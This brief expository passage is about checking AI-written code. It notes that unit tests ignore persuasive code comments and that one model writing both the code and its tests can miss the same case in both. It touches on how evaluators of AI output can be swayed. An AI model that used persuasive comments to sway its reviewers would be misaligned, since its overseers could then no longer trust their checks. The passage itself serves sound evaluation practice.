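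An evaluator can get better information from an automated check as well as from a person. A unit test runs the program instead of reading it, so a persuasive comment in the code has no effect on the result. But if the same model writes the program and the tests, it can overlook the same case in both.
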